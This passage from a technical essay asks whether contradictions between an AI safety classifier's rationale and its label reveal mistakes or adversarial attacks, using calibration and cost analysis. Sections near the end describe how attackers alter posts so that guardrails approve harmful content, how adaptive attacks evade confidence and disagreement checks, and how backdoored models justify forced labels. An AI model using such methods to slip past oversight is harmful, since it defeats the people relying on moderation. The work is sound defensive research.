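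Some classifiers' reasoning would be even easier to misread. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces LR-Guard, which normally writes no reasoning but can reconstruct it as text on request. The text gives the strongest case that a prompt is harmless, then the strongest case that it is harmful, and then compares the two. A judge should check the label only against the final comparison, since one of the two cases will nearly always support the opposite label.

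Llama's contradictions on HateXplain have the form we would expect from this mistake. A post can express negative sentiment without being hateful or offensive, so an explanation that mentions the sentiment and ends with "normal" may be consistent. Someone would have to read each explanation to tell how many really contradict their labels.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If people have checked a judge on a sample of outputs, they can use the results to correct its count. They need two figures. Sensitivity is the share of real disagreements that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of agreeing outputs that it correctly passes. If p is the true rate of disagreement, the judge will report a rate of

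q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose 2% of a classifier's outputs contain a disagreement, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. Out of 10,000 outputs, 200 contain a disagreement, and the judge flags 180 of them. It also wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,800, which is 294. It flags 474 outputs in total, so the observed rate is 4.7%, more than twice the true rate. Only 38% of the flags are correct.

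Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these numbers, that is 0.0174 / 0.87, or 2%. The result is very sensitive to the judge's specificity. The same observed rate would imply that only 0.9% of outputs contain a disagreement if the true specificity were 96%, and 3.1% if it were 98%.

People would have to check roughly 4,500 agreeing outputs to measure a specificity of about 97% to within half a percentage point. Checking 150 would leave a margin of almost three points either way, which is larger than the disagreement rate being estimated.

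A judge's precision also changes with the true rate of mismatches. In the human check by Zhou and colleagues, 15 of 18 flags (83%) were right. If the three wrong flags were all false alarms, the method's sensitivity was 75% and its specificity about 96%. At those rates, only 29% of its flags would be right if the true mismatch rate were 2%. Santano's 96% precision would probably also fall on real transcripts, which contain far fewer inconsistencies than the validation set.

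The low rates in the hate-speech study limit how much its judge could have overcounted contradictions. The judge flagged only 0.8% of the original T5's outputs on HateXplain, so even if every flag was wrong, it misflagged fewer than 1% of that model's consistent explanations. Missed contradictions are harder to rule out. If the judge caught only half of all contradictions and raised no false alarms, the true rates across the study would be 0.8% to 7.2%.

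An operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by having people read every flagged output. In the example with 10,000 outputs, they would read 474 and discard 294 as false alarms. Finding the 20 disagreements that the judge missed is much harder, because they are among the 9,526 outputs it passed. A random sample of 500 of these would contain about one.

### Why the rates are not interchangeable

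| Study | Texts compared | Outputs counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nghiem and colleagues | A classifier's explanation and its hate-speech label | All test outputs | 0.4% to 3.6% |
| Lu and colleagues | A vision-language model's rationale and its safety verdict | Wrong verdicts only | 6.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | A model's reasoning and its reply to a user | Replies to harmful requests, without prefilling | 0% to 26.2% |
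| Santano | A model's reasoning and its answer in a safety evaluation | Evaluation transcripts | 0% to 26% |

The rate of disagreement for a single classifier can vary widely depending on which outputs are counted. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 forum posts, of which 100 are harmful, and gets 50 labels wrong. Twenty of its rationales contradict their labels, including ten of those with wrong labels and eight of those for harmful posts. The rate of disagreement is 2% of all outputs, 20% of errors and 8% of outputs for harmful posts. Anyone who thought these figures came from different classifiers would wrongly conclude that some of the classifiers contradict themselves more often than others.

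The studies also counted different faults. Nghiem and colleagues included confusion between types of hate speech, and Santano included reasoning that was merely too thin. Zhou and colleagues compared the safety of two texts without checking whether one followed from the other. The similarity between the maximums of 26.2% and 26% is therefore a coincidence.

For someone running a text classifier, the hate-speech figures are the closest guide, but the rates could differ on a real platform because the test sets sampled the same number of posts for each label, while most posts on a typical forum are harmless. If the cross-trained Llama labels a third of the HateXplain posts "normal" and all its contradictions are among them, its overall rate of 3.6% would correspond to about 11% of those posts. The rate could then be close to 11% on a forum where nearly every post gets that label.

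## Whether disagreement predicts a wrong label

If labels are wrong much more often than usual when the rationale disagrees with them, an operator could use these disagreements to find mistakes, even if they occur in only a few per cent of outputs.

Disagreement is a practical warning sign because an operator can look for it using only the classifier's output, whereas the probability behind a label is sometimes hidden. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a range of models on content moderation but could not compute probability-based scores for OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, because the company's interface doesn't reveal the probabilities.

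A disagreement also gives a reviewer something specific to check. If the rationale for the post about Dave's Boilers mentions that a business advertises the number, a moderator can check the exception for advertised numbers and quickly decide whether the "unsafe" label is right. From a confidence score of 62%, the moderator would learn only that the label might be wrong.

### One mistake in every disagreement

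With only two labels, the label and the implied label are opposites in any true disagreement. If the policy gives one right answer for each item, exactly one of them is wrong. *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (2023) uses a broader term, *self-contradictory reasoning*, for correct reasoning with a wrong answer, wrong reasoning with a correct answer, and reasoning that contradicts itself. It treats reasoning as wrong if any part is wrong, so the term also covers rationales that aren't disagreements because they contain a false step but still imply the label given.

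Let w be the share of disagreements in which the label is the wrong one. The operator can keep the label, switch to the one the rationale implies, or send the item to a person. For 200 disagreements, and assuming that reviewers are always right, the number of wrong decisions would be:

| w | Keep the label | Follow the rationale | Review all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 160 | 0 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
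| 80% | 160 | 40 | 0 |

If a review costs r and a wrong decision costs m, review is the cheapest option when

r < m × min(w, 1 − w),

where min means the smaller of the two. Review is therefore most valuable when w is near 50%. If w were 95%, the operator could follow the rationale and get 95% of these items right without paying anyone.

A developer can calculate w without examining the disagreements one by one. When the label and rationale agree, they are both right or both wrong. Any difference in their overall accuracy must therefore come from the disagreements. If d is the share of outputs with a disagreement, and every rationale implies a label,

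accuracy of implied labels − accuracy of labels = d × (2w − 1).

For example, if 95% of labels and 96.2% of implied labels are correct, and the two disagree in 2% of outputs, then w is 80%. Following the rationale is better than keeping the label only if the implied labels are more accurate overall.

The studies that counted contradictions don't settle whether disagreement predicts a wrong label in safety classifiers. The household-safety audit by Lu and colleagues, for example, covered only wrong verdicts.

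*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) also gives some reason to doubt that rationales are usually the better guide. When models reached opposite answers to the same question, their reasoning was 96% as similar as when their answers matched. Mostly only the final attribution changed, although GPT-4o's reasoning did change with its answer. If safety rationales are like this, most of the text could fit either label, and the implied label might depend on the last sentence.

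### The ceiling on errors caught

Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 items and gets 500 wrong. Its rationale disagrees with its label on 200 items, and half of those labels are wrong. Someone who reviews all 200 will find 100 errors, compared with about ten in 200 items picked at random.

The flag misses the other 400 errors because the rationale agrees with the wrong label. Even if the label were wrong in all 200 disagreements, the flag would catch only 200 of the 500 errors, or 40%. In general, the share of errors caught can't exceed the disagreement rate divided by the error rate.

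The operator also can't use disagreement to rank the remaining items. With enough staff for 1,000 reviews, the operator would have to choose the other 800 some other way. If the judge model makes mistakes, a smaller share of the flagged items will have wrong labels. A judge as accurate as the one in the earlier example would flag 474 items, of which about 102 (22%) would have wrong labels.

Some faults probably affect both the label and the rationale. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, asked three versions of Llama Guard to judge a blank chatbot reply. On average, the models gave it a 62% to 63% chance of being safe if the user's request was harmless, but only 16% to 29% if the request was harmful. A blank reply can't be harmful, so the request was influencing a judgement that should have been about the reply. A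 classifier with this fault that also wrote rationales might well discuss the harmful request and then label the reply "unsafe". The rationale and label would then agree, so checking for disagreement would not reveal the mistake, although a careful reader would notice it.

### Lower consistency and lower F1

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from safety classifiers. They grouped outputs by S_pec, their combined score for policy grounding and decision entailment, and found that groups with lower scores had lower F1.

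This could happen even if every label followed from its rationale. Suppose 5% of the rationales get the policy wrong. Those rationales receive low grounding scores, and many of their labels are incorrect. Sorting by the combined score would put these cases in a group with a low F1. Using the entailment score alone would help only partly. The judge's input includes the item, so the judge may give lower scores to labels that appear wrong.

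F1 also depends on the share of items in a group that are harmful. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Its F1 is about 92 in a group where half the items are harmful and about 77 in a group where a tenth are. A lower F1 therefore shows that a group's labels are less reliable only if the groups being compared have similar shares of harmful items.

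A model can also score higher than another on consistency but lower on accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of their 3-billion-parameter classifier, each without one of the method's two training stages. On user prompts, the version with the higher consistency score (8.53 against 8.20) had a much lower F1 (74.09 against 80.59). A developer therefore can't use the consistency score as a substitute for measuring accuracy, though the two may still be linked within one model.

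A confidence score in *FACT-E* (2026) has a similar problem. The method repeatedly prompts a model to judge whether a piece of reasoning is sufficient to reach the correct answer, then averages the probabilities of the positive judgements. This requires some judgement of what the correct answer is, so a low score could mean either that the reasoning doesn't support the answer given or that the model judges the answer to be wrong.

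A better test would count disagreements with the label hidden from the reader, then compare error rates for outputs with and without one.

### An early test on question answering

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested whether bad explanations accompany wrong answers. They asked language models to answer questions about short texts and explain their answers, then checked whether each explanation was consistent (it entailed the answer) and factual (it matched the text).

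Each test had 250 questions. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Model and questions | Output order | Wrong answers | Inconsistent explanations | Inconsistent and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, multi-paragraph | Explanation first | 95 | 22 | 19 |
| InstructGPT, multi-paragraph | Answer first | 115 | 45 | 39 |
| InstructGPT, synthetic | Explanation first | 104 | 88 | 57 |
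| text-davinci-002, synthetic | Explanation first | 35 | 37 | 17 |

In the first row, 19 of the 22 answers with inconsistent explanations were wrong, but these were only a fifth of all the errors. In the last row, about half the errors had inconsistent explanations, but so did 20 right answers, out of 37 in total. An operator who automatically rejected answers with inconsistent explanations would have rejected far more wrong answers than right ones in the first case, but slightly more right answers than wrong ones in the second.

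The share of flagged answers that were wrong ranged from 46% to 87% across these four tests, so it seems unsafe to measure w on one classifier and apply it to another. These questions also had more than two possible answers, so an explanation could contradict one wrong answer and imply another.

Whether an explanation was factual usually predicted errors better than whether it was consistent with the answer. On the questions in the first row, 51 explanations were not factual, and 48 of those accompanied wrong answers. Those 48 made up half of all the errors, while inconsistent explanations accompanied a fifth. For a moderator, the equivalent would be to check whether the rationale is grounded in the policy.

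Ye and Durrett also tested whether explanations add useful information to the model's own probabilities. They trained a simple correction on 128 examples from a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The correction reached 65.4% accuracy using only the probabilities, and 68.5% when it also used the share of the explanation's words that appeared in the source text. The explanations therefore contained useful information that the probabilities lacked, but word overlap does not measure whether an explanation disagrees with its label.

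### Label probability as a rival signal

The obvious rival is the probability the classifier gave its label. A model is calibrated if this probability matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 90% of its labels with 90% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with expected calibration error. They sort labels into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weight the gaps by the number of labels:

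ECE = Σ (labels in bin / all labels) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose 600 labels have an average confidence of 98% and are 90% accurate, and the other 400 have an average confidence of 70% and are 65% accurate. The calibration error is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5, or 6.8 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues measured this for nine safety classifiers on public benchmarks. The lowest average error was 14.4% for user prompts and 11.4% for chatbot responses, and the classifiers tended to be overconfident. Two remedies did not work reliably. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities, and contextual calibration estimates a model's bias from a blank input and corrects for it. On user prompts, contextual calibration reduced Llama Guard 2's average error from 22.9% to 20.0% but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

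An operator choosing items for review can tolerate some miscalibration, because only the order of the confidence scores matters. If every wrong label had 95% confidence and every correct one had 99%, the probabilities would be misleading but would still separate the wrong labels from the correct ones. Hu found that temperature scaling cut calibration error to between about a third and a sixth of its original level without changing which items a reviewer would see first.

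Hu ran six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, drawn from seven benchmarks. These are the results per 1,000 items if people review the 200 labels with the lowest probability, calculated from the published error rates:

| Model | Wrong labels | Errors found in 200 reviews | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 136 | 78 | 57% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 173 | 72 | 42% |
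| Qwen2.5-7B | 205 | 95 | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 255 | 88 | 34% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 322 | 90 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 464 | 118 | 25% |

Random review would find 20% of the errors, so label probability is useful for finding errors with Qwen2.5-32B but only slightly better than chance with Llama. A disagreement flag might add more for a model like Llama, whose probabilities don't predict its errors well.

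The models in this table gave labels without reasoning first. Label probability may predict wrong labels less well when the model writes a rationale first. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1 even when the label was wrong. In the vision-language models studied in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), the predicted answer tended to have a higher probability when the reasoning mentioned it more often, even when that answer was wrong.

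Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. A higher answer probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but an error with reasoning on. This reversal may not occur in safety classification, but an operator should check whether a higher probability predicts correct or wrong labels before using it to choose items for review.

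### Re-sampling and stable explanations

An operator can also run the classifier several times and review items whose labels vary. Hu tested this with five answers per item. This method ranked errors less well than label probability for all six models, and less well than the models' stated confidence for five of them. One likely reason is that five answers with two possible labels can split only three ways (5–0, 4–1 or 3–2), so many items tie and the operator can't tell which to review first.

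Re-sampling is also limited, because it misses any error that the classifier repeats every time. In Na's test, it changed only 5.08% of majority labels. Althoubi found that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match one another, but when there are only two labels, each input has one possible wrong answer, so wrong answers always match. The relevant measure for a safety classifier is how often it repeats the wrong label.

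Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, make more use of the explanations. Their method samples several explanations for a question, then asks the model how well each one follows from the question. It also reads the probability of every answer after each explanation. The confidence in answer a is a weighted average:

confidence(a) = Σ weight of explanation × P(a | question, explanation)

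Rationales that follow better from the question get more weight. Suppose four rationales for the boiler post cite the exception and each give "safe" a probability of 95%, while a fifth misreads the rule and gives it 10%. The unweighted average is 78%. If the fifth gets half the weight of each of the others, the average rises to 86%.

The researchers used AUC to compare how well the methods ranked correct answers above wrong ones. GPT-4's average AUC over five sets of questions was 0.859 with stable explanations, 0.801 with re-sampling and 0.797 with answer probability. GPT-3.5's averages were 0.800, 0.789 and 0.742, in the same order.

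Becker and Soatto suggest that the method helps less on short questions that resemble classification, which would make it less useful for safety labels. Their results are mixed. On the set with the shortest questions, GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with stable explanations than with answer probability (0.779 against 0.793), but GPT-4 did much better (0.875 against 0.755). The method also needs several explanations and extra checks for every item, which could be too much computation for a busy platform.

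### Deciding when to escalate

Operators can combine several signals. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small model to predict whether a moderation label was correct and sent doubtful cases to people. The model combined label probabilities, the classifier's stated confidence, and two special answers, one for insufficient evidence and one for an unclear policy. They propose sending cases with insufficient evidence to a senior reviewer and using those with an unclear policy to improve the rules. A disagreement flag could be another input to such a system.

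GPT-4o-mini gave 150 wrong labels on a set of English texts. The published scores imply that the combined model found about 105 of these errors in 148 reviews, while the highest label probability alone would have found about 119 in 339 reviews. The gains were less consistent on videos. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the combined model was worse than label probability at ranking wrong labels above correct ones, with an AUC of 0.683 against 0.752.

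The reported savings are probably too large. Bachar and colleagues calculate cost as

m × missed errors + (r − m) × caught errors + r × correct labels reviewed.

This charges m for a missed error and subtracts m for a caught one, so it counts the benefit of catching an error twice. For GPT-4o-mini, the paper reports a cost of $38 with the combined model and $127 with no reviews. Its figures imply that a wrong label costs about $0.85 and a review about $0.54. Charging once for each of the 45 missed errors and 148 reviews gives about $118, only about $9 less than with no reviews.

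At those prices, a review costs about 0.64 times as much as a wrong label. Reviewing a disagreement would never be the cheapest choice, because the smaller of w and 1 − w can't be more than 0.5. It would be cheaper for the operator to use whichever of the label and rationale is right more often. But Bachar and colleagues based the cost of an error on lost customers. If an error could let through instructions for a weapon, m would be far higher and a review would usually be worthwhile.

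For most classifiers, removing the label probabilities from the combined model raised costs more than removing any other signal. Removing stated confidence raised them by roughly 5% to 15%, which suggests that a classifier's text can add useful information beyond its probabilities. But Bachar and colleagues left reasoning out of their main results because it inflated confidence and harmed calibration. None of their signals measured whether a rationale agreed with its label.

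### The missing comparison

None of these studies shows how many errors a disagreement flag would catch that a low label probability would miss. The two signals may flag many of the same errors. A rationale that supports "safe" will often lower the probability of "unsafe", so a classifier that still answers "unsafe" may do so with low confidence. An operator who reviews low-confidence labels would then have reviewed the item without the disagreement flag.

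Suppose the 200 least confident labels include 90 errors and the 200 disagreements include 100. If 80 errors are on both lists, an operator who reviews both finds 110 errors, only 20 more than by reviewing the least confident labels alone. If the lists share no errors, the operator finds 190. The operator can't tell which case applies from the number of errors on each list.

A fair test would hold the number of reviews fixed. Researchers would first set aside the least confident labels for review, then compare the number of errors in the remaining disagreements with the number in an equal-sized group of the next least confident labels. If the disagreements contain more errors, flagging them is worthwhile. Researchers would also measure the label's probability with and without a rationale, since the rationale may distort it, and include the cost of running a judge model on every output.

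The test would need a lot of labelled data. At a disagreement rate of 2%, 10,000 items would yield about 200 disagreements, enough to estimate a w of 50% to within about seven percentage points. A set the size of Hu's would yield about 28, with a margin of roughly 19 points. Hu has released each model's labels and confidence scores for every item, so researchers could reuse the items and the scoring. They would still have to run classifiers that also write rationales.

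## Whether disagreement reveals an attack

Some wrong labels result from an attack. Someone who wants to keep a harmful post online, or get a harmful request through to a chatbot, may alter the text so that the classifier labels it "safe". If the alteration affects the label and the rationale differently, the two might disagree, which could reveal the attack.

An operator could look for contradictions without having seen the attack before. This is useful because classifiers often do badly on unfamiliar attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the best of ten classifiers was 85.3% accurate on the full test set but 33.8% accurate on new prompts not taken from public datasets.

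### What an attack can disturb

Suppose someone posts a neighbour's home phone number on the forum and alters the post to get a "safe" label. Whether the classifier's rationale and label disagree depends on which of them the alteration changes.

| What changes | Rationale | Label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "This is a private person's number, which the rule forbids." | unsafe | agreement, and the attack fails |
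| The label alone | "This is a private person's number, which the rule forbids." | safe | under-enforcement |
| The rationale alone | "A business advertises this number, so the exception applies." | unsafe | over-enforcement |
| The judgement behind both | "A business advertises this number, so the exception applies." | safe | agreement, and the attack succeeds |

A check for disagreement is most useful when an attack changes only the label, because the rationale still describes the violation. If the attack changes only the rationale, the forum still blocks the post, and the attacker gains little unless the false reason persuades a moderator on appeal. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) shows that, in models that select part of a text as their rationale, attacks can change the selected text without changing the prediction. Training these models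 to make more robust predictions did not make their rationales much more robust.

If an attack changes the judgement behind both the label and the rationale, the two will still agree, so checking for disagreement won't reveal the attack. A moderator who reviews the post will also see a plausible reason for approving it.

This last case could well be the most common among successful attacks. If one early judgement produces both the label and the rationale, as Na argues, an attack that changes the judgement will change both. If the label instead depends on the rationale, an attack that corrupts the rationale will usually change the label too. Contradictions should therefore come mainly from attacks that break the link between the label and the rationale.

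Some attacks stop the classifier from producing a label, so no comparison is possible. In the 2025 robustness study, two classifiers sometimes wrote harmful material instead of judging the prompt. An operator should probably block such items and count them separately.

### A precedent in face recognition

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) tried a similar idea on images. Tiny changes to a photograph can make a face recogniser name the wrong person, even though the eyes, nose and mouth look the same to a human. The researchers reasoned that the model must be relying on something other than those features.

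To find which of the face recogniser's internal units responded to a nose, for example, the researchers put different noses on the same face, then the same nose on different faces. They selected the units that changed in the first case and stayed steady in the second. They then made a second version of the recogniser that strengthened those units and weakened others. If the two versions named different people, the system flagged the photograph.

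The method detected 94% of manipulated images on average across seven kinds of attack, and wrongly flagged 9.91% of ordinary ones. An earlier method detected 55% and wrongly flagged 23.3%.

In a 2019 evaluation, Nicholas Carlini reported that the defence detected 0% of attacks that aim for any wrong name rather than a particular one. He kept generating images until one got past the defence, without designing them around it. Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, reproduced that failure, then changed one setting and detected all the examples that had got through. But those examples had been selected to pass under the old setting, so this doesn't show that the defence would withstand repeated attempts under the new one. Ma, Ye and Mehnaz also could not reproduce the original detection rates without choosing a different setting for most of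 the attacks, and they do not report how many false alarms the new settings caused.

Ma and colleagues point out that the check misses any image that fools both versions in the same way. The last row of the forum table shows the same weakness.

The comparison with safety classifiers is also imperfect. Tao and colleagues built their second version to rely more on features that people can recognise, but nothing comparable makes a classifier's written rationale reflect what the classifier relied on. *NeuroTrace* (2026) stays closer to the original idea by looking for signs of manipulation in how information flows through a model. Its detectors worked across several kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers.

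### Rationales as protection

Before language models routinely wrote free-text rationales, researchers asked whether rationales could make a model harder to fool. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) studied models that first select part of a text and then predict from that part alone. In principle, such a model can leave misleading text out of its selection.

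This helped on four of five tasks. On beer reviews, misleading text reduced an ordinary model's accuracy by 34.3 percentage points and the rationale models' accuracy by about 6. On hotel reviews, it reduced the ordinary model's accuracy by 20.2 points. The rationale models lost 34.8 and 43.2 points because they often selected the misleading words. Training on rationales chosen by people did not improve robustness.

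On a fact-checking task, one model was 91.1% accurate when it selected the real evidence and left out the misleading sentence, but 73.6% accurate when it did the reverse. Wrong labels were thus more common when the rationale was corrupted. This is partly because these models predict from the rationale alone, whereas a safety classifier can also use the whole post.

### The closest evidence

No published study appears to have measured how often a safety classifier's rationale and label disagree on attacks compared with ordinary items. Wang and colleagues come closest, counting under-enforcement and over-enforcement on benchmarks that include attempts to get around safeguards, but they do not separate those attempts from ordinary items.

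The most relevant measurements come from question answering. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged models' answers eight times without offering new evidence. When a model first switched from a right answer to a wrong one, they checked whether its reasoning still supported the right answer.

| Model | General knowledge | MMLU-Pro (harder, 14 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
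| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 34 of 67 (51%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 23 of 179 (13%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12 of 14 (86%) | 9 of 17 (53%) |
| Gemma-4-31B, reasoning within its answer | 4 of 21 (19%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |

This is good evidence that pressure can change an answer without changing the reasoning, at least in models that reason in a separate channel. A second judge model, GPT-4o, read 100 of Qwen's mismatches and inferred the same answer from the reasoning in 86. It found no clear conclusion in 13 and a different answer in one.

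The results are less informative about false alarms. Li and colleagues also regenerated the answer to match the reasoning whenever the two disagreed. On the general-knowledge questions, this did harm in 56% of cases and corrected a mistake in 13%. They attribute the harm to the reasoning, which often mentioned the wrong answer the user had suggested. But regenerating an answer can do harm only when the original answer was right, so many of the disagreements may have been false alarms.

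Challenging an answer over several turns is also quite different from altering a single post. A forum's classifier usually reads a post once, and the post's author can't argue with the classifier.

Another study suggests looking for bad reasons instead of contradictory ones. In *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) examined models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone trained into the model so that a chosen feature of the input forces a particular output. They gave each model its forced label and asked it to explain why the label was right. The explanations supported the label, but often with poor reasoning. One model justified a positive label for a film review by saying that "unflinchingly" sounded positive, although the review described the film as "unflinchingly bleak and desperate".

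GPT-4o distinguished these explanations from ordinary ones with 97.5% accuracy. A check for disagreement would have missed most of them, since the reasons agreed with the label. Checking whether the rationale makes sense for the item might therefore catch attacks that change both the rationale and the label. However, a simple statistical model did slightly better (98.8%) using only the model's internal probabilities, so the written explanation may not be necessary to detect attacks.

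*TraceGuard* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained separate verifiers to read a model's reasoning and flag any step that the earlier steps don't support. It tested these verifiers on 4,100 examples from arithmetic, common sense and symbolic puzzles. A 4-billion-parameter verifier averaged 91.0 to 95.0 out of 100 at detecting three kinds of corrupted reasoning, compared with 50.7 to 69.1 before training. It scored highest on a group that includes conclusions that don't follow from valid steps, which is the closest equivalent to a rationale that disagrees with its label.

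When the reasoning was sound, the verifier correctly judged 90.6% of arithmetic examples, 95.1% of symbolic ones and 99.5% of common-sense ones. The false-alarm rate may be lower than these figures imply, because an example counted as a failure if the verifier misjudged even one step. GPT-5.6-Terra, a general-purpose model given only instructions, scored at least 99% on every kind of example. But Guo and colleagues generated the corrupted reasoning themselves and kept only examples two judge models had approved, so real attacks would probably be harder to detect.

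Other warning signs have worked better on some kinds of manipulation than on others. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested six checks that don't require knowing the right label. The best check for one kind of manipulation had an AUC of 0.95 but did no better than guessing on another kind, for which confidence scores had an AUC of 0.85.

### Why most flags would be false alarms

Even a signal that is much more common in attacks can be a poor way to find them if attacks are rare. Let a be the share of items that are attacks, t the share of attacks that produce a disagreement, and f the share of ordinary items that do. The share of flags that are attacks is

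a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × f).

As an invented example, suppose 1 item in 1,000 is an attack, and the rationale disagrees with the label on 20% of attacks and 2% of ordinary items. Out of 100,000 items, 100 are attacks. A check that flags every disagreement would flag 20 of those attacks and 1,998 ordinary items. Only about 1% of the flagged items would be attacks, and the check would miss the other 80 attacks.

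The result depends heavily on how common attacks are:

| Share of items that are attacks | Attacks flagged per 100,000 items | Ordinary items flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 1,998 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 1,980 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 53% |

Even if every attack produced a disagreement, attacks would make up only 4.8% of the flags when 1 in 1,000 items is an attack. For half the flags to be attacks with a 20% detection rate, the disagreement rate on ordinary items would have to fall from 2% to 0.02%.

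These figures assume a perfect judge. A judge that catches 90% of disagreements and wrongly flags 3% of consistent outputs would flag about 4,700 ordinary items and 20 attacks, so only 0.4% of its flags would be attacks. The face-recognition check would have had the same problem. It detected 94% of attacks but also flagged 9.91% of unmanipulated images, so if 1 image in 1,000 were manipulated, fewer than 1% of its flags would be attacks.

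An operator could reduce false alarms by ignoring over-enforcement, since an attacker who wants a post approved has failed if the label is "unsafe". If half of ordinary disagreements are under-enforcement, this would double the share of flags that are attacks to about 2%. Reviewing the other 98% might still be worthwhile if they contained enough ordinary mistakes, but that is a different reason for running the check.

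### Unusual rates across an account or over time

An account's rate of disagreement could be more useful than any single disagreement. With the same figures, an ordinary account that submits 200 items will have about four disagreements, while an account that submits 100 attacks and 100 ordinary items will have about 22. If the operator investigates accounts with at least 15 disagreements in 200 items, it will usually catch the attacking account, and fewer than one ordinary account in 10,000 should reach that number by chance.

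That calculation assumes that ordinary disagreements occur independently, which is optimistic. Someone who writes about medicine or crime may regularly submit borderline items, which may produce more disagreements. Comparing an account with its own history, or with other accounts that discuss similar subjects, would be fairer than using one threshold for everyone. An attacker could also spread attempts across many accounts.

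The operator could also watch the disagreement rate across the whole platform. If the platform handles 100,000 items a day and attacks rise from 0.1% to 1% of them, disagreements would rise from about 2,018 to 2,180 a day. Chance alone would typically move the daily count by about 44 up or down, so a rise of about 162 would stand out.

A rise in disagreements would not show its cause, however. A news event, a new policy or an update to the classifier could easily have a larger effect than an attack. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding retrieved documents to the classifier's input changed an average of 10.9% of its labels on user prompts. If a chatbot company had just introduced document retrieval, an increase in disagreements might have nothing to do with attackers. A rise is better treated as a reason to read a sample of the flagged items than as grounds for blocking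 anyone.

### A test that would settle the question

Researchers could compare each attack with an unaltered version of the same item. Otherwise, a high rate of disagreement might only mean that the attacks involved difficult subjects. Researchers would also need a large set of ordinary items, both harmful and harmless, in realistic proportions. Measuring a false-alarm rate as low as 0.02% would take roughly 100,000 ordinary items, which would yield only about 20 false alarms.

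The people or models reading the rationales should not see the labels or know which items are attacks. Researchers should report results separately for attacks that changed the label and attacks that failed, because a check that mostly flags failed attacks would give little protection. They should also test the check on kinds of attack that were not used to develop it.

Evaluators should also score the label and the evidence cited for it separately. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) evaluated models that look for malicious instructions in images of web pages. Models with almost the same detection scores differed ninefold in how often they both detected an attack and located the evidence for it. A disagreement is more likely to help a moderator if the rationale points to the right part of the post.

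Disagreement should also be compared with low label confidence, which is easier to measure when the classifier's probabilities are available. In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that low confidence was good at ranking manipulated inputs above others, but missed 36% to 73% of successful attacks on language models at a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

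The most important test is against an attacker who knows that the check exists. In tests by Yao and colleagues, the confidence check missed 95% to 100% of the successful attacks that were designed to evade it. Asking a second language model to classify the same input didn't help either, because it nearly always gave the same wrong label. A disagreement check could also fail if attackers learn to change the rationale along with the label.

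Having to change both the label and the rationale might still make attacks harder. Suppose attackers who don't know about the disagreement check change the label in 300 of 1,000 attempts, and the check flags 60 of those, leaving 240 undetected. Once attackers know about the check, perhaps only 150 attempts succeed and it flags five, leaving 145. The detection rate falls from 20% to about 3%, but fewer attacks get through. Researchers should therefore report the share of all attempts that both succeed and escape detection, with and without the check.

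## Training a classifier so that its label follows its rationale

A developer who would rather not review contradictory outputs can try to train the classifier not to produce them, but training can remove a contradiction without correcting the mistake. For the post about Dave's Boilers, the classifier's rationale applies the exception for advertised numbers, but its label is "unsafe". Training might change the label to "safe", which corrects the mistake. Or it might change the rationale to "The post gives out Dave's phone number, which the rule forbids". That leaves the label wrong and removes the contradiction that would have revealed the mistake.

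A rationale-first classifier reads an input x, writes a rationale r, and then gives a label y, so its output has probability P(r | x) × P(y | x, r). To make the label follow the rationale, training has to make the second factor depend more on r. Most published methods train on the whole output, so they can reduce disagreement by changing either factor.

### Rationales written to fit a known label

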